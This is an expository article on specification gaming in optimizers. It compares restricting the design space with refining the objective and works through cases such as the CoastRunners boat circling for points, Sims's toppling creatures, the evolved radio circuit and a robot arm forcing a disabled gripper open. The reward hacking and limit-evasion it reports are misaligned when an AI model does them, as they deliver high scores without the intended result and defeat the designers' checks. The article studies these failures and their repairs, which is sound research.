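# Restricting the design space versus refining the objective in open-ended optimization

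## What an optimizer may build and what it is scored on

In computing, an optimizer is a procedure that searches a set of candidates for one with a high score. The candidates may be robot bodies, electronic circuits, computer programs or ways of playing a game. Optimizers are useful where people can measure a good result more easily than they can design one. But the score only approximates what the designer wants, and the search responds only to the score, so it sometimes finds a candidate that scores well but misses the purpose. Such a candidate is a specification exploit, which many researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a list of around 60 examples.

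A designer who discovers an exploit can restrict the design space, the set of candidates the optimizer can produce, to exclude the exploit. Alternatively, the designer can refine the objective, the score, so that the exploit no longer raises it.

### How an optimizer works

An evolutionary algorithm works much as an animal breeder does. It starts with a population of candidates, each stored as a digital genome, and scores them with a formula called a fitness function. It keeps the better ones, copies them with small random changes, and repeats the process for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot that is meant to walk and whose fitness is the distance it travels before it falls. Because the score measures only distance, the algorithm breeds from the controllers that travelled farthest, whether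 or not they walked.

Reinforcement learning usually improves a single agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that selects its action in each situation, to collect more reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-cleaning robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. If the designer rewards the robot for reducing visible clutter, it may learn to hide things in the wrong cabinets.

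Both methods address the problem of maximizing an objective f(x) over every candidate x in a design space X. A candidate might be a genome or a policy. The evaluator is whatever computes f, such as a physics simulator, a test suite or a person watching a video. A designer can change the design space, the objective or the evaluator.

**The design space X.** Dharna and colleagues describe a team that trained a controller for a tokamak, a fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. The controller held the plasma steady, but partly by using coils that served another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's allowed actions and retrained it. The new controller held the plasma steady without the strain.

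**The objective f.** Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller objective would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

Another team had people judge from video clips whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The team then added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth, which improved the measurement without changing the criterion.

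### Hard limits and penalties

A hard limit is a condition c(x) ≤ 0 that every candidate must meet. If no leg may be longer than 50 centimetres, c(x) is the length of the robot's longest leg minus 50. A robot with a 51-centimetre leg is then excluded, however fast it runs. A penalty leaves that robot in the design space and lowers its score. The optimizer maximizes f(x) − λc(x), where the designer chooses the coefficient λ. The robot loses λ points for its 51-centimetre leg, but it still scores higher than it would with a 50-centimetre limit on its legs if the extra centimetre raises f(x) by more than λ.

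A large enough λ makes the penalty equivalent to a hard limit, provided that the penalty applies only to violations, so that the designer subtracts λ·max(0, c(x)). Suppose that no two candidates' scores differ by more than R before the penalty, and that the smallest possible violation is δ (one centimetre, if legs come in whole centimetres). A violator then loses at least λδ points, so if λ is larger than R/δ, every violator ranks below every permitted candidate and the winner is the same as under the hard limit.

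The plain form f(x) − λc(x) also rewards staying further inside the limit than necessary. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which no value of λ leads to the best permitted choice. Restated as a maximization, the score is −cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, and the limit is sin(x) ≤ ½. The score rises with x, so the best permitted choice is x = π/6, exactly at the limit. With the plain penalty, any λ below 1 leads the optimizer to x = π/2, where sin(x) is twice the limit. Any λ above 1 leads it to x = 0, which satisfies the limit but has the lowest possible score. At λ = 1, these two end points tie for best.

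If the penalty is proportional to the violation and zero within the limit, any λ above √3 (about 1.73) puts the best x exactly at π/6. If it is proportional to the square of the violation, which is also common, the best x is always slightly over the limit. For large λ, the excess in sin(x) is about 0.29/λ. A large penalty can therefore match a limit exactly or only approach it, depending on the penalty's shape. For problems where the aim is a solution with few nonzero entries, *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ0 regularization and its penalty problem* (2016) proves that a large enough finite coefficient gives exactly the solutions of the hard limit, under a mild condition on the penalty function. When the data are noisy, the usual least-squares penalty probably shares no solution with the hard limit at any coefficient. Very large coefficients also make the computation numerically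 unstable, which *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) repeats as common knowledge.

Penalties are also awkward to set. A limit has readable units, such as centimetres, while the penalty coefficient λ is an exchange rate between two quantities that may have nothing in common. Ramirez and colleagues wanted a neural network with half of its parameters at zero, and finding a coefficient that achieved this took seven full training runs. They also argue that limits help accountability, because relaxing a stated limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They object to penalties for non-negotiable requirements but accept them for preferences.

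The search can differ even when a penalty and a limit on the design space lead to the same best design. Under a penalty, the optimizer may still build and test designs that violate the constraint, which is harmless in a simulator but can be harmful in a tokamak. Researchers study how a search should treat such designs.

### The CoastRunners boat race

In the video game CoastRunners, players understand that the aim is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets beside the route, but none for progress along the course. OpenAI trained an agent with the game score as its reward, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a hit, and it steered in a large circle timed to strike each one just as it came back. Although the boat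 caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course in the normal way.

The evaluator counted the game's points correctly. The problem came from combining that score with what the agent was free to do, and a designer could have prevented it in several ways.

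The designer could have changed the reward, for instance by basing it on distance covered along the course. Krakovna and colleagues class the target points as a badly designed shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate steps that is intended to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Ignoring any discount on later rewards, this roughly means that the bonus for each move equals the change in some fixed function of the game's state. The bonuses around any closed loop then add up to zero, so circling earns no net bonus.

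Changing the track might also have worked. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably would not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had been without a lagoon. The scoring rule would have stayed the same, but the design space would no longer have included the behaviour, because the agent would have had nowhere to perform it.

The designer could also have limited the allowed moves, for example by ending the run when the boat leaves the main course. That rule would exclude the lagoon without changing the map or the score.

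These arguments are based on the game's layout, since OpenAI's post doesn't describe a rerun with any of the three changes. Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies: imitating human players, asking people to rate episodes, and learning a common-sense reward from many similar games. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough.

The three changes would probably not have been equally durable. If the lagoon were removed, the score would still reward hitting targets rather than finishing, so another cluster of targets could support another loop. Rewarding progress would remove the reason to circle anywhere, although a careless measure of progress could also have a loophole. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes this as normal in evolutionary computation. The experimenter patches the fitness function, and the patch may lead to a different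 exploit that also needs a patch.

If each target gave points only once, that could count as a change to the reward, because a second hit earns nothing, or to the track, because the targets no longer reappear. Dharna and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they separate cases in which the reward itself is flawed from cases in which the environment is "insufficiently constrained", meaning that the reward is reasonable but glitches or omissions let the agent bypass the task. The first group generally calls for a new reward, and the second for bug fixes or explicit constraints. They concede that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", because reward and environment define the task together.

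Two cases from Dharna and colleagues show that whether a problem is classed as an environmental weakness or a flawed reward can depend on how it is fixed. Agents in a StarCraft II combat task ran out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well on their behalf. The researchers changed the boundary logic, so the case counts as an environmental weakness. Dharna and colleagues write that it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalized the handover instead. In a hide-and-seek game on an endless plain, the hiders ran away, and the researchers added both walls and a penalty for distance, so the case could have gone under either heading. It is therefore safer to classify cases by what the designers changed than by what seemed to be at fault. Formal definitions of hackability avoid the problem by fixing the set of policies in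 advance.

### Open-ended search

In the boat race, the designer could at least have studied the map. Open-ended search aims to keep producing new and varied results rather than stop at one optimum, so the designer cannot list in advance what it will build. Some of these systems do not even have an explicit objective. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that compete for processor time and memory, where whatever copies itself persists. A designer who dislikes the outcome has no formula to edit and must change the rules of the digital world instead.

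Restricting the design space and refining the objective are both harder in open-ended optimization. A restriction has to name the feature it forbids, and nobody can name features of designs that do not exist yet. An objective has to rank candidates its author never imagined. Lehman and colleagues note that the outcome of many programs cannot be predicted without running them.

Limits can also exclude the results that make the search worthwhile. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual quantum-optics experiments from a toolbox of standard laboratory parts. Krenn was looking for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles, and thought the available parts allowed at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a state with 10. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know. If Krenn had coded nine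 dimensions as a limit, perhaps to screen out simulator errors, the search would have discarded its best result. Restricting the program to real components kept the experiments buildable without excluding that result.

### Two collections of first-hand accounts

Much of what people know about exploits and their repairs comes from researchers' own stories, and two collections contain many of the best-documented ones. For the older collection, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 accounts, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. This "greatest hits" collection, as they call it, includes misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs, but also results that beat the experimenters' expectations and results that resemble biology.

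The newer collection, by Dharna and colleagues, appeared in August 2026 and extends the idea to the rest of machine learning. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are new and 10 come from interviews, papers and blog posts. The organizers posted a call on social media and in their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers they believed had a good story. The call asked for cases in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped lead both projects, and Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the 2020 list of exploits, is an author of the newer one, so the three sources are less independent than they look.

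Neither collection supports an estimate of how often optimizers go wrong. The figure of 32 out of 90 reflects what the editors found worth printing. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the runs in which the optimizer did what its designer wanted, and people don't submit those. The problem may also be more common than the literature suggests, because Lehman observes that researchers tend to see a failed fitness function as their own mistake, fix it before the real experiment begins and leave it out of the paper. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. Their conclusion is believable because they run such experiments every day, but it is not a measurement, and they propose a survey of practitioners as a next step.

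The collections may well also overstate how often patches fail, because a chain of failed patches makes a better story than a fix that worked the first time. They are much better evidence of mechanism, that is, of what a particular optimizer did, what its designers changed, and what the optimizer did next.

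## Simulated bodies that fell over instead of walking

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that walked, swam and jumped in a simulated physical world. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that controlled the turning force at its joints. A single genome described both, so the search could alter a creature's shape as freely as its movements. That freedom produced ways of moving that a person would have struggled to design, but it also let some creatures score well without walking.

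### Sims's toppling creatures

Sims scored walking by a creature's average speed over the ground during a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, and hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snakelike motions. Lehman and colleagues report that they instead became tall and rigid, and fell over. A tall body starts with potential energy that its muscles didn't have to supply, and falling converts that energy into speed. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them farther. Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* has a video with outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

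Falling probably came before walking because each small change towards it raised the score. A random body that is top-heavy moves its centre of mass a little by tipping over, and a slightly taller descendant moves it a little further. Walking raises the score only once several joints work together.

Sims changed the test so that creatures could not score by toppling over. Before scoring began, he ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so an unstable tower fell before its movement counted. With this rule, the runs that selected for walking produced creatures that shuffled, crawled, hopped or moved like inchworms.

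The repair changed the test's starting position, which lowered the score of any body that depended on an initial fall. The design space stayed the same, and speed was still the measure. Sims did not have to forbid any shape or choose a maximum height. The system did have some design limits for other purposes. Sims discarded creatures with too many parts, and creatures whose parts still overlapped after a short simulation meant to push them apart.

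Toppling was also a problem when Sims had pairs of creatures compete for control of a cube between them. A tall creature could win by falling onto the cube. Sims again let the bodies settle, and also made each creature start behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so that taller creatures had to start farther back. These rules discouraged the strategy, but some creatures still reached the cube by falling forward onto it.

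### What a height limit would have done

Sims could have limited height instead. A simple model estimates how much speed a body of a given height could still score by falling. When a uniform rigid pole of height h topples about its foot, its centre of mass starts h/2 above the foot and ends on the ground, h/2 to the side. Over ten seconds it averages h/20 metres per second, so a ten-metre pole scores 0.5 metres per second without using any muscles. The pole must land within the ten seconds, and a ten-metre pole that starts one degree off vertical lands in about 4.3 seconds.

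If no creature may be taller than H, toppling scores at most H/20. A creature that walks at speed v therefore outscores every toppling pole when H < 20v, so for one that walks at 0.2 metres per second, the limit must be below four metres. A lower limit may also slow the walkers, but usually by less than it reduces the score from toppling. For bodies that walk in a similar way, speed grows roughly with the square root of leg length, so halving every height halves the toppling score but cuts walking speed by only about 30 percent.

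The condition H < 20v determines which design is best, but not which one the search will find. Early in a run there are no good walkers, so the toppling poles compete with creatures that barely move. A creature that shuffles along at 0.02 metres per second beats the poles only if the height limit is below 40 centimetres. If a designer sets the limit by the speed of a competent walker, poles may fill the population long before such a walker appears.

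The height limit also depends on how well the designer understands the cheat. A standing pole of mass m and height h has potential energy mgh/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If all of that energy went into sliding along the ground with friction coefficient μ, the pole would travel h/(2μ). With μ = 0.5, that distance is h, twice what toppling covers, so the safe height limit drops from 20v to 10v. A body that rolled could go farther still. Letting the body settle before the test starts removes the energy of an unstable pose, however the body would have used it.

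Settling also has a gap, because a tall column on a flat base is stable and could stand through the settling period, then topple after a small kick. If the column is ten metres high and one metre wide, its centre of mass needs to rise only about 2.5 centimetres to tip over the edge of the base, and then falls about 4.5 metres. Lehman and colleagues mention no such creature among those Sims evolved, but a height limit would have capped the score it could get by falling, so the two repairs would have complemented each other.

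A designer could also penalize height or run a longer test. Subtracting slightly more than 0.05 metres per second for each metre of height would remove any gain from toppling, but it would also lower the scores of tall creatures that walked. A toppling pole of height h averages h/(2T) metres per second over a test of T seconds, while a steady walker's average doesn't depend on the test's length. A one-minute test would therefore cut the ten-metre pole's score from 0.5 to about 0.08 metres per second, but it would require six times as much simulation.

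### Krčah's jumping creatures

Peter Krčah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator, and changed the scoring rule after the first exploit. The first rule scored the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. According to Lehman and colleagues, it produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. It also occasionally produced tall towers that did not move but scored well because their centre of gravity was high from the start.

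Krčah then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower no longer scored well, because that block stayed on the ground. But some extremely tall creatures improved the jumping score almost tenfold. Each had a few large blocks, resembling a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the somersault swung the foot high into the air. The foot had started as the lowest block, so the somersault counted as a jump. The scores alone looked like a success, and Krčah discovered the problem by watching the creatures move.

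Both rules rewarded body length. A uniform tower of height h scores h/2 under the first rule, and a pole that turns upside down can score almost h under the second. Another rule might have measured how far the centre of gravity rose above its starting height. The tower would then score zero, and the somersaulting pole would score little more than the height it gained from its kick. But a long creature that lay flat and then reared up could still score as much as half its length without leaving the ground.

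A height limit alone would not have fixed the second rule. Under a 15-centimetre limit, a pole that turned upside down could still raise its foot by up to 15 centimetres, about twice as high as the real jumpers got. To make the somersault lose, Krčah would have needed a limit of about 7 centimetres, which would have excluded the real jumpers because they were 15 centimetres tall. A wider range of height limits would work for walking, because a walker keeps gaining distance for as long as the test lasts, whereas a jump is brief.

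### Bodies with bounded dimensions

Sims's search could create a body from scratch. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, instead started from existing simulated bodies and let a reinforcement learning algorithm adjust their dimensions while it learned the policy. Each dimension could change by at most 75 percent in either direction. Material density and motor settings stayed fixed.

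One body was a four-legged "Ant" with three parts in each leg. Three numbers described each part, two for its length and one for its radius, which gave the algorithm 36 numbers to adjust. The other was a two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world, where the algorithm could change the length and width of four leg parts. Ha trained each version ten times and reported these average scores:

| Task | Original body | Adjustable body | Adjustable body, rewarded for smaller legs |
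|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,139 | 5,267 | not tried |
| Two-legged walker, easy ground | 345 | 354 | 330 |
| Two-legged walker, obstacles and pits | 300 | 326 | 312 |

The adjustable bodies scored higher on all three tasks, and on the obstacle course they also made learning faster. In the run that Ha describes in detail, the walker with an adjustable body solved the course in under 1,400 generations, or 12 hours of computing. With the original body it took almost 4,600 generations and 40 hours. A designer who had fixed the body completely to prevent exploits, instead of letting it vary within bounds, would have lost these gains.

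Many of the dimensions finished at or close to a bound. In Ha's detailed run on easy ground, all four leg parts of the walker shrank to exactly a quarter of their original width, the minimum allowed. In the Ant, five of the twelve leg parts grew to at least 169 percent of their original length, and four shrank to 25 or 26 percent of their original radius. The changes would probably have been larger without the bounds, so the bounds partly determined the final designs. Ha chose the range to preserve the intended structure of each body, with every part still pointing the same way. Any range narrower than plus or minus 100 percent would do this, so that goal does not determine how much freedom is best.

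Ha also tried the two-legged walker without the bounds. The algorithm then usually lengthened the rear legs early in training, which let the walker tumble farther along the course. With a scaling rule that had no upper limit, it more easily produced an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit. Sims's creatures had behaved the same way 24 years earlier, with a different learning method. Ha presents these runs as outtakes and gives no scores for them, so the evidence is weaker than for the bounded bodies.

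The task already had a penalty for falling, but the penalty was no longer large enough once the algorithm could change the walker's body. The task description *BipedalWalker v2* lists a little over 300 points for moving forward to the far end and a deduction of 100 points for a fall. With the original short body, a fall covers little ground, so the deduction makes falling a bad choice. But a walker earns 100 points for covering a third of the course, so a body tall enough to fall farther than that gains more points than it loses. In the current version, described in Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, a run ends when the main body touches the ground or the walker passes the end of the terrain. A tall enough walker might therefore pass the end while still in the air and avoid the deduction altogether.

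Bounds can also limit how far a refined objective can be exploited. In another experiment, Ha rewarded the walker for using less material by multiplying its reward by 1 + log(original leg area / new leg area). On easy ground the legs shrank to 8 percent of their original area, which multiplied the reward by about 3.5 if the logarithm is natural. The bounds kept each leg part to at least a quarter of its original length and width, and so at least 6.25 percent of its original area, which capped the multiplier at about 3.8. Without the bounds, the multiplier would have kept growing as the legs shrank, and a walker that made some progress with almost no legs could have scored very well.

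Very short legs could not get past the obstacles on the obstacle course, so under the new reward the algorithm made the legs thin but kept them long enough to cross. Their area was 27 percent of the original. A designer who wanted the lightest adequate legs would have had trouble choosing that size as a limit in advance.

The main drawback of such bounds is that they exclude new kinds of body. Ha acknowledges that the method can only tune an existing design, not invent one as Sims's system did. But Ha argues that a game designer who needs a two-legged character has no use for a better-scoring body of another kind, such as a large ball that rolls to the exit. Wang and colleagues (2022) give a similar reason for keeping changes within the designer's expectations. They warn that uncontrolled optimization can produce a very different shape from the one the user had in mind, and argue that subtle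 changes to the initial design can be enough to improve performance.

More recent work on physical robot designs also checks the body before training. *Draft* (2026) presents a tool that generates four-legged robots from parameters and filters out infeasible designs. Its three test robots include a light, fast "Cheetah" and a heavy "Bear" with more than six times the Cheetah's joint torque. The simulator limits each joint to what the design's motors can deliver, and the training reward penalizes unwanted behaviour such as touching the ground with the upper leg. The method thus uses hard limits for what a motor or body can physically do and penalties to shape the gait. All three robots passed the filter, so comparing them cannot show how much the filter helped.

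### Bodies that exploited simulation errors

Limits on the body help less when the simulator's physics is wrong, because an ordinary body may be able to exploit the error. Sims encountered this with swimming creatures. The first version of the simulator used the Euler method, which advances in small time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each one. It was accurate enough for typical motion, but its errors built up when body parts moved quickly. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures twitched small parts rapidly and gained "free energy" that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

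A weight on an ideal spring shows why fast twitching was so effective. Each Euler step of length Δt multiplies the system's energy by 1 + ω²Δt², where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the energy grows by about 4 percent every second if the weight swings once per second, and about fiftyfold if it swings ten times per second.

The jumping creatures exploited a different bug. When two of a creature's parts touched at their corners in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air. Sims patched both faults, and the published system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. The creatures then evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics. A speed limit on body parts might also have stopped the twitching, but it would have excluded creatures that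 swam quickly without exploiting a bug.

Later researchers often restricted bodies more tightly than Sims had. Ha suggests this may be because unrestricted searches so easily exploit their simulators, and cites robots made of soft cubes as an example. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, built such robots in a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell could be empty or contain one of four materials: two kinds of muscle that expanded and contracted at different times, a soft support tissue and a stiff one. The score was how far the robot's centre of mass moved during ten muscle cycles. They wanted to widen the design space, because they suspected that rigid blocks had held back earlier work. Adding a second and then a third material improved performance.

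The grid did not prevent exploits. Lehman and colleagues recount that in Cheney's work on soft robots, the simulator saved computing time by using shorter time steps only for robots with more cells, on the assumption that larger robots were less stable. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, and the force made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

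A cell that moves downward at speed v can sink up to vΔt into the ground before the simulator detects the contact, where Δt is the time step. If the simulator then pushes the cell out like a spring of stiffness k, the cell gains up to ½k(vΔt)² of energy that no muscle supplied. Doubling the time step can therefore quadruple the extra energy from each contact.

The researchers raised the minimum size of a robot, increased the damping where robots touched the ground, and changed the time step calculation so that cells sank in less. The first change limits the designs, and the other two correct the evaluator. Results became more realistic, but it is unclear from the account how much each change contributed. The minimum size excluded the tiny robots that had exposed the flaw, along with any small robots that moved without exploiting it. The new time step corrected the cause of the flaw, which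 somewhat larger robots might otherwise have exploited too.

A penalty on size could have made the problem worse. In their 2013 experiments, Cheney and colleagues multiplied each robot's score by the fraction of the grid it left empty, so a robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 possible cells kept 60 percent of its score. The penalty was meant to resemble the effort of carrying extra weight, and it changed the robots' body plans with little loss of speed. But a robot of five cells would keep 99.5 percent of its score, so in a simulator that gives tiny robots free energy, this penalty would push the search towards the exploit.

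### A 20-metre lens and overlapping atoms

Some absurd designs are easy to forbid, but only after someone has seen them. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search for lens systems like those in cameras and telescopes. Its best result performed twice as well as the solutions that an earlier, non-evolutionary method had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The experts had not specified a maximum thickness because they had never needed to. Such a limit would have ruled out this design while excluding almost nothing useful, since no lens maker wants a lens that thick.

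Other kinds of expert knowledge are harder to turn into a limit. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each candidate with a standard criterion from geology. The search found layouts with very high scores, but they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that an expert dismissed at once. A limit on thickness needs only a single number, but a rule against unnatural geology would have to describe what natural geology looks like.

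William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for a new structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search minimized the energy that the model calculated. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model so that atoms could not overlap, and the next search produced another result that scored extremely well but broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

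Instead of correcting the model, the physicists could simply have set a minimum distance between atoms. This could also have kept the search close to arrangements on which they had tested the model, much as Ha's bounds kept the walker close to a body for which the penalty for falling worked. Lehman and colleagues do not say which law the new arrangement broke, so it is unclear whether a minimum distance would have prevented the second failure.

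## Robots, circuits and digital organisms that got around a limit

A height limit removes every taller body from the design space, so no search can find one. Other limits are less direct. A designer disables a motor, withholds a component or filters out certain candidates, expecting this to prevent a particular result, but in several well-known cases the optimizer produced that result anyway.

### Robots that recovered a disabled ability

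Ecarlat and colleagues wanted a robot arm to learn to move a small box around a table to as many different places as possible. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that sorts behaviours into categories and keeps the best candidate it finds in each. With a working gripper, the arm grasped the box and even launched it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected that the arm could only push the box around clumsily.

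Lehman and colleagues report that the search found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper open. In one sequence, the arm pushes the box towards its base, moves the closed gripper closer to the base, and then sweeps fast across the table. The sweep spreads the fingers, which then grip the box firmly. The arm can then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

A stronger lock would have made the fingers harder to reopen, but the arm could still have forced them apart by pressing the box between them, unless the lock could withstand any force the arm could produce. The researchers could also have changed the score to count only places that the box reached by sliding, which would have removed the reward for grasping it.

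In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control a simulated robot arm called OSCAR-6, which had to reach a target point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that a bug they had introduced had disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole robot towards the target. It repeated this movement until it reached the target.

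Friction in the main joint would explain why the slow half of the movement didn't cancel the fast half. A slow turn of the elbow pushes on the main joint too weakly to move it, but a fast swing that stops abruptly drags the rest of the arm along. The accident is informative because the task stayed the same while one motor stopped working. The arm still did what the researchers wanted, so the new movement was not a specification exploit. The arm could still reach the targets without the motor, though the search was slower and the movement more awkward.

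Antoine Cully's team worked on a six-legged robot that could adapt to damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. Before any damage occurred, the MAP-Elites algorithm built a collection of gaits in a simulator, sorted by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. It searched for the fastest gait for each combination of fractions. The team assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any foot ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

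This was possible because the simulation excluded the first few tenths of a second, to measure the steady gait rather than the starting position. The robot could therefore flip over before foot contact counted. The delay in Cully's experiment opened a loophole, whereas Sims's settling period, which also delayed scoring, had closed one by removing the energy of a fall. The result was still welcome, because a robot with six damaged feet might need to walk on its elbows.

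All three cases have the same explanation. Forbidding some motor commands rules out a result only if no permitted sequence of commands produces it. A robot can often use its body and surroundings to produce the same result in other ways, such as using the box to open the gripper or inertia to turn the arm. To exclude a result reliably, a designer has to measure it. Ecarlat's team, for example, could have rejected any run in which the gap between the fingers changed. Cully's condition did apply to a measured result, but it covered only contact with the feet, not with the rest of the legs.

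### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a regular rate, and he deliberately withheld capacitors. The oscillator was to run at 25 kilohertz (25,000 cycles per second). Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. Slow oscillators need large capacitors, which are hard to build into a chip, so engineers generally add them outside it at some expense.

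The equipment described in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) had ten transistors on a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. A computer set the switches for each candidate circuit and measured the real circuit, so there was no simulator to exploit.

In early trials, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation. This failed because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, which left the search with nothing to improve. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. The final score was

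a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample. The score thus rewarded strength, steadiness and closeness to 25 kilohertz. Below 60 hertz, a circuit earned only a, because the equipment might otherwise have mistaken the 50-hertz hum of the British mains supply for oscillation.

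Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1 percent of the target and outputs of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a radio receiver needs.

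The sampling period was too short to expose them. The equipment took 20 readings of each circuit, 0.1 milliseconds apart, which covered 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency. The radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

The formula also gave substantial credit to unsteady signals. The constant k made a steady signal at the target frequency worth 3 points. If a is in volts, a radio circuit with an output of 50 millivolts scores 0.05 points for strength. If its frequency averages 25 kilohertz but varies between 20 and 30, it scores another 3 × 20/30 = 2 points, for a total of 2.05. A perfectly steady oscillator with an output of 100 millivolts scores 3.1. The radio gets about two thirds of the oscillator's score even though it produces no oscillation of its own.

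The score was therefore mostly at fault. Half of the runs found real oscillators without capacitors, so the restriction did not make exploits inevitable. It probably made them more likely, because real oscillators were harder to find. With capacitors available, the radios would have scored just as high but faced stronger competition from real oscillators.

Layzell could have required an output of at least 100 millivolts, which would have ruled out the radios. But if this rule had applied from the start, it would also have removed the early points for weak noise that the search needed. Layzell could have avoided this by adding a stricter rule late in the run or by taking a second measurement several seconds after the first.

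A metal enclosure might have blocked the radio signals, but the circuits also depended on their surroundings in ways Layzell could not have listed in advance. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while connected to his oscilloscope, which displayed their output but also provided a path to zero volts. Some evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although the laboratory had good power supplies and filters. They ran again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order.

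Withholding capacitors did not remove capacitance either, since the switches and wiring have small amounts of it. Bird and Layzell intended this, because earlier experiments suggested that evolution could use such stray properties for timing. Even so, they could not fully explain how the successful oscillators worked. When they simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected, the circuits did not oscillate. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent.

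The radio interested Bird and Layzell more than it troubled them. They argue that a simulation cannot produce a truly new kind of sensor, because the programmer decides beforehand which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. They knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensors. In 1958 Gordon Pask put electrodes into a metal salt solution, where iron threads grew between them, and rewarded useful growth with more current. In about half a day, the device could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. Using a simulator would have prevented the circuit from becoming a radio, but it would also have ruled out new kinds of sensor.

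Other evolved oscillators scored well in different unintended ways. In *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), circuits met their target by aliasing, in which a fast signal looks like a slow one because it is measured too rarely. At 1,000 readings per second, for example, a 1,100-hertz signal gives the same readings as a 100-hertz one. Bird and Layzell prevented this with a converter that measured frequency directly. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second. Their best circuit produced the right number of pulses but at irregular intervals, and its frequency later strayed from the target by up to 100 hertz. Bird and Layzell's steadiness term would have lowered such a circuit's score.

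### Thompson's chip without the usual design rules

Adrian Thompson removed limits that engineers normally impose. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that distinguishes a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. He evolved it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections a computer can reconfigure.

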